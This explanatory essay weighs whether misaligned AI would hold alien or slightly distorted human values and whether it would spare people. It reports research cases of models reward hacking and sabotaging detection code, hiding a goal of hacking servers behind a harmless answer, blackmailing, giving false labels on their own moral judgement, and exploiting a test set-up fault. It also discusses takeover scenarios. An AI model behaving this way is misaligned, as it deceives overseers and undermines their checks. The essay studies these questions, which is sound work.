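So it matters what kind of AI people build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* agrees that alien motivations, and perhaps even small flaws, are a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. But developers could instead try to build AIs that follow instructions in safe ways, which would tolerate more error. Barnett's point is more reassuring about such AIs than about maximisers. In either case, developers now have a way to describe what people value, which removes one reason to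 expect an AI's goals to be alien.

### What models seem to value now

Claude's ordinary behaviour is good, but that is not enough to refute Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied about 308,000 conversations in which Anthropic's Claude models had to make value judgements. The values Claude expressed most often, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, are not alien and show little distortion.

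But in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect helpful behaviour on a normal day both from an AI that deeply wants to help people and from one with weirder drives that usually line up with helpfulness. They therefore look at edge cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the misbehaviour on the book's list is recognisably human, because people have long used blackmail and a chatbot that spouts antisemitism is copying real people.

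The experiments so far mostly support the critics about what goes wrong, and they support Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard it is to predict.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred. The researchers then gave each outcome *x* an average score μ*ₓ* and a spread σ*ₓ*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

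P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the gap equals the combined spread, it is about 84%. These scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, so those models' preferences were more consistent. They were also odd. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

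Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it is a good example of training producing preferences that developers didn't choose. But caring more about some nationalities than others is a distorted human value, not an alien one. The test may also have exaggerated the distortion. A model that has to pick one of two options can't answer that all lives are equal, so a slight lean in its answers can look like a firm exchange rate. And a model's answer to a survey question may be a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled a hospital.

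Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more dramatic effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, malicious advice and praise for prominent Nazis.

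The researchers also trained a model on the same sort of code, but in this version the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model didn't become misaligned in the same way, so the code alone can't explain the result. A natural explanation is that someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably a bad person in other ways too, and the first model learned to act like such a person.

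Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly call this a strange result of training on a few thousand pieces of bad code. But an AI that announces it wants to enslave humanity is behaving like a film villain, whereas we would expect something like Mink to have goals that nobody had thought of putting in a film.

Research on the characters that models play, or personas, fits this explanation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that chatbots normally play. The researchers found a similar pattern in models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, where it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This is some evidence that developers build the assistant partly out of people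 the model has read about. When the researchers pushed models a long way from the assistant, the models often began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style. That style is strange, but models can learn it from the many people who have written that way.

The assistant's character can also change during the kind of training that companies actually use. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it hasn't. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked.

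The model learned to cheat and got worse in other ways at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In one case, when asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless answer. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks, which is the kind of shallow repair Bensinger complains about.

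The researchers found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because permission to cheat gave it less reason to see itself as a cheat. This counts in favour of MacAskill, since developers noticed a problem and found a way to reduce it, which evolution couldn't have done. But the researchers were already looking for the problem, in a model too weak to do much harm, and the fix didn't eliminate the misbehaviour.

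The false labels that Claude Opus 4.8 gave in the tests by Lynch and colleagues also look more human than alien, since dishonesty for a good cause is a common human behaviour. They're still worrying, because the model acted on its own moral judgement when its developers wanted an honest label.

These findings don't refute Yudkowsky's current prediction. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, he says that training may get parts of an AI's goal roughly right in familiar conditions, while the outcome that scores highest on that goal is very different. Such an AI could look human, or slightly warped, until it had many more options. The tests could also easily miss an alien preference, because *Utility Engineering* used outcomes that people had described in ordinary language, which wouldn't have included a string of nonsense like Mink's favourite.

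For models like today's, distorted human values are a better guess than alien ones. How well that guess applies to later AIs depends partly on how they learn. After training models on human text, companies already train them further with a great deal of trial and error, on tasks where a program checks the answer and no human example is needed. If a system learned most of what it knows this way, there would be less reason to expect it to resemble people. No experiment has yet tested what happens to a model's values after it has spent years thinking them over or has designed its own successor.

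## Whether goals close to human ones would still ruin the future

If training gives AIs distorted human values rather than alien ones, it matters how much distortion would ruin the future. Yudkowsky thinks a small amount would. Value fragility is the thesis that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a future with little value by the standard of the right ones. If it is true, an AI with nearly human goals could be about as bad for us as one that wanted paperclips.

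Human values are complex if describing them takes a lot of information, and fragile if a small mistake in the description loses most of the value. A long novel is complex, but it's still readable with a few misprints. One wrong digit makes a PIN useless, even though it's only four digits long. So the fact that people care about hundreds of different things doesn't necessarily mean an AI would have to get them all exactly right to keep most of the value.

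### Three minds with something missing

Yudkowsky argues for fragility in *Value is Fragile* by imagining minds that have almost all of human value.

One hypothetical AI has every human value except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover, made an important discovery or helped a friend, when none of this has happened. Philosophers call a device that does this to people an experience machine. Yudkowsky says the future would have been good if the mind had wanted the real things as well as the feelings.

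The last mind values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored. All agents must decide how long to keep trying new things before settling for the best so far, and human boredom is only one answer to that problem. Someone who moves to a new town might try ten restaurants and then always go back to the best one. Most possible maximisers would explore for as long as exploring helped and then repeat their best option forever. Humans also want some novelty for its own sake, which is a quirk of how we evolved.

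The essay makes the fairly modest claim that more than one possible single blow would destroy all value, though not every one would. Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim Yudkowsky makes elsewhere, that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created with it would fall off rapidly. The three minds don't support this claim about small changes in almost any direction, because each has lost an entire component of human value.

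### Faces without noses

This is Grace's main objection. She says human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But AIs that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. She looked at a website of AI-generated faces and found almost none with anything blatantly wrong, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning showed how well a machine can learn such things from examples.

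She also finds it hard to describe a small error that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little too much about satisfaction and too little about joy. It isn't obvious why that would be a disaster, even across the whole cosmos. She also lists a more worrying possibility, in which an AI sees how little people do to change things, concludes that they want everything to stay the same and crushes all attempts at improvement. But that AI has misunderstood us badly, so its error is hardly small.

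People have different values, and they would probably still differ however long they thought about them. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. Human values therefore fill a region rather than a single point, and Grace argues that a future decided by an AI with values in that region would be no worse for you, in expectation, than one decided by other humans. That could still be a large loss if you would much prefer a future decided by your own values. A wider region around this one includes values that incentives can keep in line, like those of a cruel man who behaves well to stay out of prison. Grace expects this wider region to be smaller for very capable AIs.

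On this view, an AI's values need to be close enough to the intended ones but don't have to match them exactly. Grace expects more training data to bring them closer. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

Her generated faces are less reassuring than they seem, because a generator produces a typical face, whereas a maximiser looks for the outcome with the highest score. The image a program rates most face-like, out of all possible images, might be something nobody would recognise. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that adversarial examples, which are images people have altered in ways that wouldn't fool a human, can fool image models. It adds that such models may still be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike those in their training. This is reassuring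 about AIs that choose among ordinary options, but not about one that searches all options for the highest score.

### When a good measure stops working

People often measure one thing because they care about another. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Such measures are called proxies, and they tend to become less useful once people aim at them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

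Suppose you want to be healthier and decide to maximise your step count. If you choose from what people do on a normal day, you'll probably go for a walk, which is good for you. But if you consider every possible option, you'll get a far higher count by strapping the counter to a machine that shakes paint, which does nothing for your health. This is called extremal Goodhart, where a proxy that works among familiar options fails at the extremes.

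In "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith describes the following as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility. Let V be the true value of an outcome and W the score a slightly misaligned AI gives it. V and W are correlated among familiar outcomes. But a powerful AI searches a far larger set, in which they are no longer correlated, so knowing that an outcome has the highest possible W doesn't help you estimate its V. Your best estimate is then the average V across the whole set. If the set contains every arrangement of matter, the average outcome is probably a cloud of gas or dust.

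Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the connection breaks down. Random noise wouldn't be enough to break it. Suppose W is V plus a random error, and that V and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Among outcomes with a W of 10, the average V is 5. That is only half the score, but outcomes with higher scores are still better on average.

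An error that stays small everywhere wouldn't be enough either. Suppose V and W never differ by more than ε for any possible outcome. Let *v* be the best outcome by V, and *w* the best by W. Then

V(*w*) ≥ W(*w*) − ε ≥ W(*v*) − ε ≥ V(*v*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because V and W are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because *w* has the highest W. If the two scores run from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than 1, the AI's favourite future is at most 2 points worse than the best one. This limit doesn't depend on how clever the AI is or how hard it searches.

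So an AI's values can be slightly wrong about every possible future without doing much harm. The danger comes from values that are nearly right about familiar situations but very wrong about others. A mind that never got bored might agree with us about most ordinary days, because they never repeat exactly, but disagree completely about the value of repeating one experience forever. Grace's evidence is mainly about how well AIs learn familiar things, so it doesn't establish how far apart V and W would be in a future unlike anything in the training data.

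### A theorem about what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that leaving something out of a goal can, under certain conditions, do unlimited harm. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can tell a robot about only J of them, where J is less than L. The robot's proxy goal increases with each of those J attributes and doesn't depend on the others. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

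Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute's floor is zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing.

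| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does some good at first because the system had too little revenue and engagement. It then does harm, even as its own score keeps rising. Designers who checked only halfway through would have been pleased with the proxy.

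The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one weren't, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this isn't surprising and may not be bad. In the table, the designers end up only about two points worse off than they started.

The second theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. For any utility level *u*, however low, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will leave the human with *u* or less if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of this kind if and only if, for every *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the human is compact. In this model, that means no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the human's utility stays at *u*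 or above.

A case with two attributes makes the condition clearer. Let *x* be in the proxy and *y* be missing from it, with *x* + *y* at most 0, and let both start at 0. If the human's utility is *x* + *y*, the robot can raise *x* to a million and lower *y* to minus a million without making the human any worse off. The condition fails, and so does the guarantee of disaster. Now suppose the utility is

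U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ.

Each unit of *y* the human loses now hurts twice as much as the one before, while each extra unit of *x* helps less. The utility starts at −2 and ends at −2.5 if the floor of *y* is −1, but at about −1,024 if the floor is −10. Many human needs are more like this second case, since losing the last tenth of your food is much worse than losing the first.

The theorem doesn't cover an AI that cares about every attribute but gets the weights slightly wrong. Suppose the value of a future is joy multiplied by freedom, and an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between them. An equal split is best. An AI that maximises joyᵃ × freedom¹⁻ᵃ puts a share *a* of the resources into joy. If *a* is 0.55, the future has 99% of the best possible value. If *a* is 0.9, it has 36%, and if *a* is 1, it has none, so Grace is right that these are very different mistakes.

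However, an AI could give joy and freedom nearly the right weights and still combine them in the wrong way. If it maximised 0.51 × joy + 0.49 × freedom, it would put everything into joy and leave no freedom, so joy × freedom would be zero. The AI gives both components almost equal weight, but it wrongly treats more joy as making up for having no freedom at all. Nobody would notice this mistake by watching the AI in a world where people always had some of each.

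The model also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the others for resources. In ordinary life, many good things come together, as eggs and healthy hens do, and getting one without the other can take a lot of skill. A superintelligence might have that skill, so this point is more reassuring about weaker AIs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to let the robot's goal refer to the full state of the world, so that the robot can avoid having much effect on things nobody mentioned. The second is to have the human update the proxy as the world changes. In the example, the designers might add wellbeing once they noticed it falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can, in theory, benefit the human even if the robot behaves as badly as its current proxy allows.

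One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) describes a version in which the robot moves slowly enough for this interaction to work. A superintelligence might well not move that slowly, and most agents have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews also includes a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Other people's utopias

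The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't specific to AI. It could apply to any two agents, A and B, with slightly different values on reflection, meaning the values each would settle on after thinking them through properly. In this general form, value fragility means that a future optimised very hard for A's values would be worth little by B's. Carlsmith asks what follows if A and B are both human.

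Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in an experience machine. Yudkowsky presents both as ways to lose everything of value. If these friends would still hold their views after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

Moral theories that agree about daily life can also lead to very different futures. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would help a sick neighbour, but with control of the universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to trains that share a stretch of track, where it doesn't matter which train you take until the lines split and carry you to opposite ends of the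 map.

Even classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which state is the best possible pleasure. Each group would then fill its galaxies with something the others thought almost worthless. Egoists have a simpler problem, because each wants good things for a different person.

People might agree on values if they reflected for long enough, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings. But Carlsmith says that nobody has shown these similarities are enough, and that assuming so is suspiciously convenient. Without some such assumption, the argument implies that you should distrust everyone else, and even your future self, who might read a book and come away with slightly different values.

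Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, even as dictators of the universe, would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If he's right, small differences in values don't always ruin the future, and anyone who thinks they would in an AI's case has to explain why. One reason may be that AIs start out less like us than other people do. Our confidence in other people is also untested, though, since no human has ever controlled a galaxy.

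He suggests that we may be asking too much of shared values. Societies have never relied on everyone having the same utility function. They also use laws, incentives and checks on power, so people don't have to trust their neighbours with unlimited control. But spreading power among several AIs wouldn't help much if all of them were indifferent to people.

A commenter on the essay argues that if new powerful agents with different values were always bad for you, ordinary population growth would be too, and it doesn't seem to be. The commenter adds that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

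### Falling short without an AI takeover

Humans might lose most of what the future could offer even if they stay in charge. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future with survivors would be, in expectation, less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. At 80% and 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

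MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend this view of fragility in their essay "No Easy Eutopia". They define the percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone can think such a gamble is better than a given future and still think taking it would be wrong. This measure requires any two futures to be comparable, so it doesn't suit every moral view.

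They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, and the environment has recovered. They describe how even this world might miss most of the value it could have had. It might be far too small, since a galaxy could hold billions of times as much flourishing as our solar system. It might treat conscious digital beings as property. Its people might devote themselves to friendship and learning when only pleasure matters, or to pleasure alone when friendship and learning matter too. Often, no choice would satisfy all reasonable moral views.

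To show how one flaw could be so expensive, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. They let each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth

(½)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. So most futures in this model fall far below a tenth of the best feasible one.

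This depends heavily on how well each factor usually turns out. If all five are 0.98, the product is 0.90, which is enough for what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a eutopia, so an AI that learned all five factors nearly perfectly would do very well. Neglect and mediocrity lower the product much more than slight errors do, as in the example of joy and freedom.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument from moral theory leaves less room for error. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would get about one part in 20 billion of the value it could have had. They also think the best possible uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. If so, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, and a slightly mistaken idea of the best kind of experience could lose most of the value.

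Views with an upper limit on value can be just as demanding. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half the maximum value, and that good and bad things are added up separately and weighted equally. Then one star's worth of misery subtracts half the maximum, even if people fill the other 10²² stars in reach with happiness.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find it hard to construct a plausible view that is more relaxed than this. Still, many people would reject a theory on which a hundred billion happy lives are nearly worthless because there could have been more. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion also assumes that nobody seriously tries to bring about the best outcome. The future could still go well if enough people did, though the two argue in a companion essay that this is unlikely.

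Their standard is also much higher than an AI would need to meet to leave room for flourishing humans. Everyone in the common-sense utopia flourishes, even if that utopia achieves less than a tenth of the best feasible value. An AI with nearly human goals might likewise waste most of the universe and still leave billions of people living well. And if humans on their own would achieve less than a tenth, an AI that achieved a tenth would do no worse than they would.

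## Whether a small amount of concern for humans would be enough

An AI with mostly alien goals might still leave people something if it cared about them slightly and keeping them took few enough of its resources. Paul Christiano told Soares in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that this may take only a billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources, so even a very faint preference for keeping people could be enough.

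The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Split among eight billion people, that is roughly a millionth of a cent each. Christiano says most societies would spend far more on goals they hardly care about. People protect the environment, avoid killing strangers and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

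Sunlight is another way to estimate the price. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with Earth's own radius R, about 6,370 km. By the time the light gets here, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is about 150 million km. Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4π*d*² = (R / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Our bodies need much less than that. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, if an AI could turn sunlight into food without waste.

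These are shares of a single star, but an AI that meant to settle other galaxies would lose more by waiting. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If keeping Earth livable took an extra month, as Christiano guessed, the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Matolcsi allows that the AI could lose as much as one part in a hundred million from a year's delay if aliens were expanding towards us.

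### Why cheapness isn't a motive

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who think superintelligences would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a shell of collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of the roughly $170 billion fortune held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't send someone $77 just because he can afford it, and that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare the sunlight just because the loss would be small.

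Yudkowsky means this as a narrow point. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted one, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, far fewer than the number of things he could buy.

The essay therefore refutes the argument from size alone, but not Christiano's, because he also thinks the outcome depends on what the AI wants. The disagreement is about how likely an AI is to want to give us even a billionth of its resources.

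Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. Part of his explanation is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that solving hard problems takes persistence. In one security test, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found an unrelated fault in the test's set-up and used it to start a copy of the program that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but a persistent AI could still let some sunlight reach Earth if it had any reason to.

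Soares told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and that this possibility mattered little compared with losing the stars. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter said that people worried about AI shouldn't claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone if that is false, just as climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. The demand is fair, because Soares co-wrote a book whose title says that everyone dies.

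### A slight preference may not earn a slight share

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees with Christiano that extremely weak motives could keep people alive. A commenter on the piece thinks this confuses caring slightly about something with giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want some variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the universe is still at least a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, so the AI would have to prefer one inhabited Earth to a galaxy of whatever it likes best.

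Greenblatt replied that he would call the fruit buyer's attitude to apples a slight preference. By slight caring, he means being willing to give up a billionth of whatever you have, however rich you turn out to be. He thinks this motive is natural and that people have it. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. Another commenter found it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as humans are, because that insensitivity would damage many of its other abilities.

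Under Greenblatt's definition, slight caring is almost automatically enough, so the open question is whether training would produce that kind of caring. Christiano's examples don't settle this, because $100 a year is trivial for humanity in absolute terms as well as in proportion, and nobody has ever had to choose between a hundred billion stars and a cause they barely care about.

An AI might also spare people without weighing them against stars. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that training on human culture could give an AI a respect for other beings' boundaries. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, just as it would leave octopus people alone. This respect would hold however many stars there were, like the rule in the earlier example that guaranteed people a billionth of everything.

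### Bad ways to care a little

Even a guaranteed share of the universe might not do people much good. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings. One is for "free people getting what they want", and the AI spends a billionth of the universe on it. They then ask how the AI might interpret those words.

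An AI with a small amount of concern for humans might grant every wish within an energy budget, but then humanity would survive only until someone wished for its destruction. The AI might prevent this by separating people and granting their wishes individually, but all except the most careful would then ruin their own minds or lives. Or it might build a small, pleasant world and satisfy every preference people seem to have, including desires for spite and revenge, which they might have outgrown given the chance.

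Other cases go wrong more slowly. An AI might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest. It might let them change but keep nudging them towards its own strange tastes. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. If it didn't want to spare much matter, it might copy human brains into a computer and leave the copies alone. The first copy to take control of the simulated world could then rule it until the stars burned out.

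Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions, and they don't expect an AI to get even this far. People do pick up odd preferences from whatever they come across. The two say somebody will probably bring 41 stones into the house after reading the book's parable about nests, just to make a point. They guess that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even an AI that absorbed preferences from everything it read would care about Hell as much as Heaven unless it was also biased towards the preferences people speak well of.

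They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they'd probably get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them. Soares gave Christiano the same answer. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he didn't count being replaced by an improved imitation as survival.

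The supplement also distinguishes an AI with some humanlike drives from one that has all human values at a low weight. Suppose an AI has every human value, weighted at a billionth, and can completely satisfy its other goals. Once it has done so, it would use everything left over according to human values, just as the AI that had enough crystals left people the last tenth of the universe. But an AI that has only something like curiosity and a love of conservation might investigate the universe without being conscious of it, and keep an edited version of humanity as a specimen. Giving it more resources wouldn't make it want people to be free. Even a nearly complete set of values could fail, as in Yudkowsky's future without boredom.

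One reply is that an AI that cared about what people want could ask them. Greenblatt means this kind of caring when he talks about respecting the actual preferences of existing intelligent beings. Most people would object at once to being edited, ruled by nematode-lovers or stuck with the morals of 2025, and an AI that respected their preferences would stop. The wish-granting cases are harder because people get exactly what they ask for. But an AI that was unsure how to help could leave people alone, which takes much less understanding of what is good for them.

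Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In a footnote, they say an AI wouldn't need a separate copy of every human value, because in principle it could have a single goal that refers to people and whatever they are trying to do. But they think current methods are much too crude to produce such a goal.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes called respect for existing preferences a very narrow target, and said that if we had reason to expect it in an AI, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow. The commenter thought this generalised from one example. Another commenter questioned whether humans have such respect at all, and imagined a planet of conscious aliens who mostly want to build a superintelligence that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many people would want to stop them by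 force, and the aliens would strongly object. This is a good example of kindness that its beneficiaries would hate, but it is an extreme case. People who would step in to save the children might leave most other alien customs alone.

If an AI's weak motives can save us, they can also harm us. An AI might slightly want Earth to have a bigger economy, a healthier ecosystem or more rewarding work for a personal assistant, and any of these could go badly for people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep people alive with few resources while doing something else that destroyed Earth. This makes extinction less likely, but it isn't obvious that people would flourish after losing their planet.

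### The case of the monkeys

Humans haven't killed off all the much weaker animals they live alongside. A review in Transformer, a publication about AI, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book never convincingly explains why people let monkeys live when wiping them out might serve human goals better. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that in practice humanity has not valued monkeys more than the timber and farmland it can get by destroying their habitats.

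The reply is right that human concern has given monkeys little protection. But sparing monkeys means leaving them forests that people could farm, and land is scarce. If Christiano's figures are right, sparing humans would take a far smaller share of an AI's resources than sparing monkeys takes of ours. On the other hand, many humans are fond of monkeys, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to be fond of us. The comparison suggests that weak concern often isn't enough when acting on it would take a noticeable share of resources, but it is little evidence about what happens when that share is a billionth.

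### Trade and threats

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it benefited from it. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would need 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

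This shows that trading with Sylvania is better than ignoring it, but not that it's better than taking its land, because the calculation assumes the Sylvanians stay alive and keep what they have. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they could get more by taking their land. An AI would likewise have a selfish reason to leave us our sunlight only if we could use it to make something the AI valued more than what its own machines could make with the same light. Yudkowsky says it would be odd if we could.

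People might try to strike a deal earlier, agreeing to release the AI in return for a promise of half the universe. Soares objects that the AI has a reason to keep such a promise only if people can tell beforehand whether it will. If they would release it either way, it gets more by breaking the promise. He thinks anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to check could probably have built a friendly one instead.

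He doesn't think threats would work any better. An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, so a clever AI would have a policy of ignoring them. Matolcsi agrees that people shouldn't threaten AIs, though mainly because he thinks it would be wrong.

Soares does find it plausible that an AI would store human brains as data in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might then revive us and give us somewhere to live. But the AI would still have killed everyone, so this hardly counts as the AI sparing us.

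### Bribing an AI through simulations

Matolcsi's proposal depends on the AI's uncertainty about whether its world is real. Suppose some civilisations like ours build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They could then simulate many worlds in which a young AI has just taken over, in enough detail that the AI can't tell it is in a simulation. If a simulated AI changes itself so that it will never harm the people on its Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on. A real AI that had just taken over our world would have to consider that it might be one of the simulated ones.

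Suppose sparing people costs the AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is simulated. If *s* is the probability that it is simulated, sparing people pays when

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

which means when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators can raise *s* by running more simulations. Let *p* be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, let all the others lose control to an AI, and let each success run N simulations. If the AI is equally likely to be any of the AIs in its position, then

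*s* = *p*N / (*p*N + 1 − *p*).

If 1% of civilisations succeed, each success needs to run only ten simulations and give away 100 planets. If only one in a million succeeds, each must run about 100,000 simulations and give away a million planets. In general, if a fraction *p* of civilisations succeed, each success must give away roughly 1/*p* planets, which a civilisation that owns billions of galaxies can spare unless *p* is extremely small.

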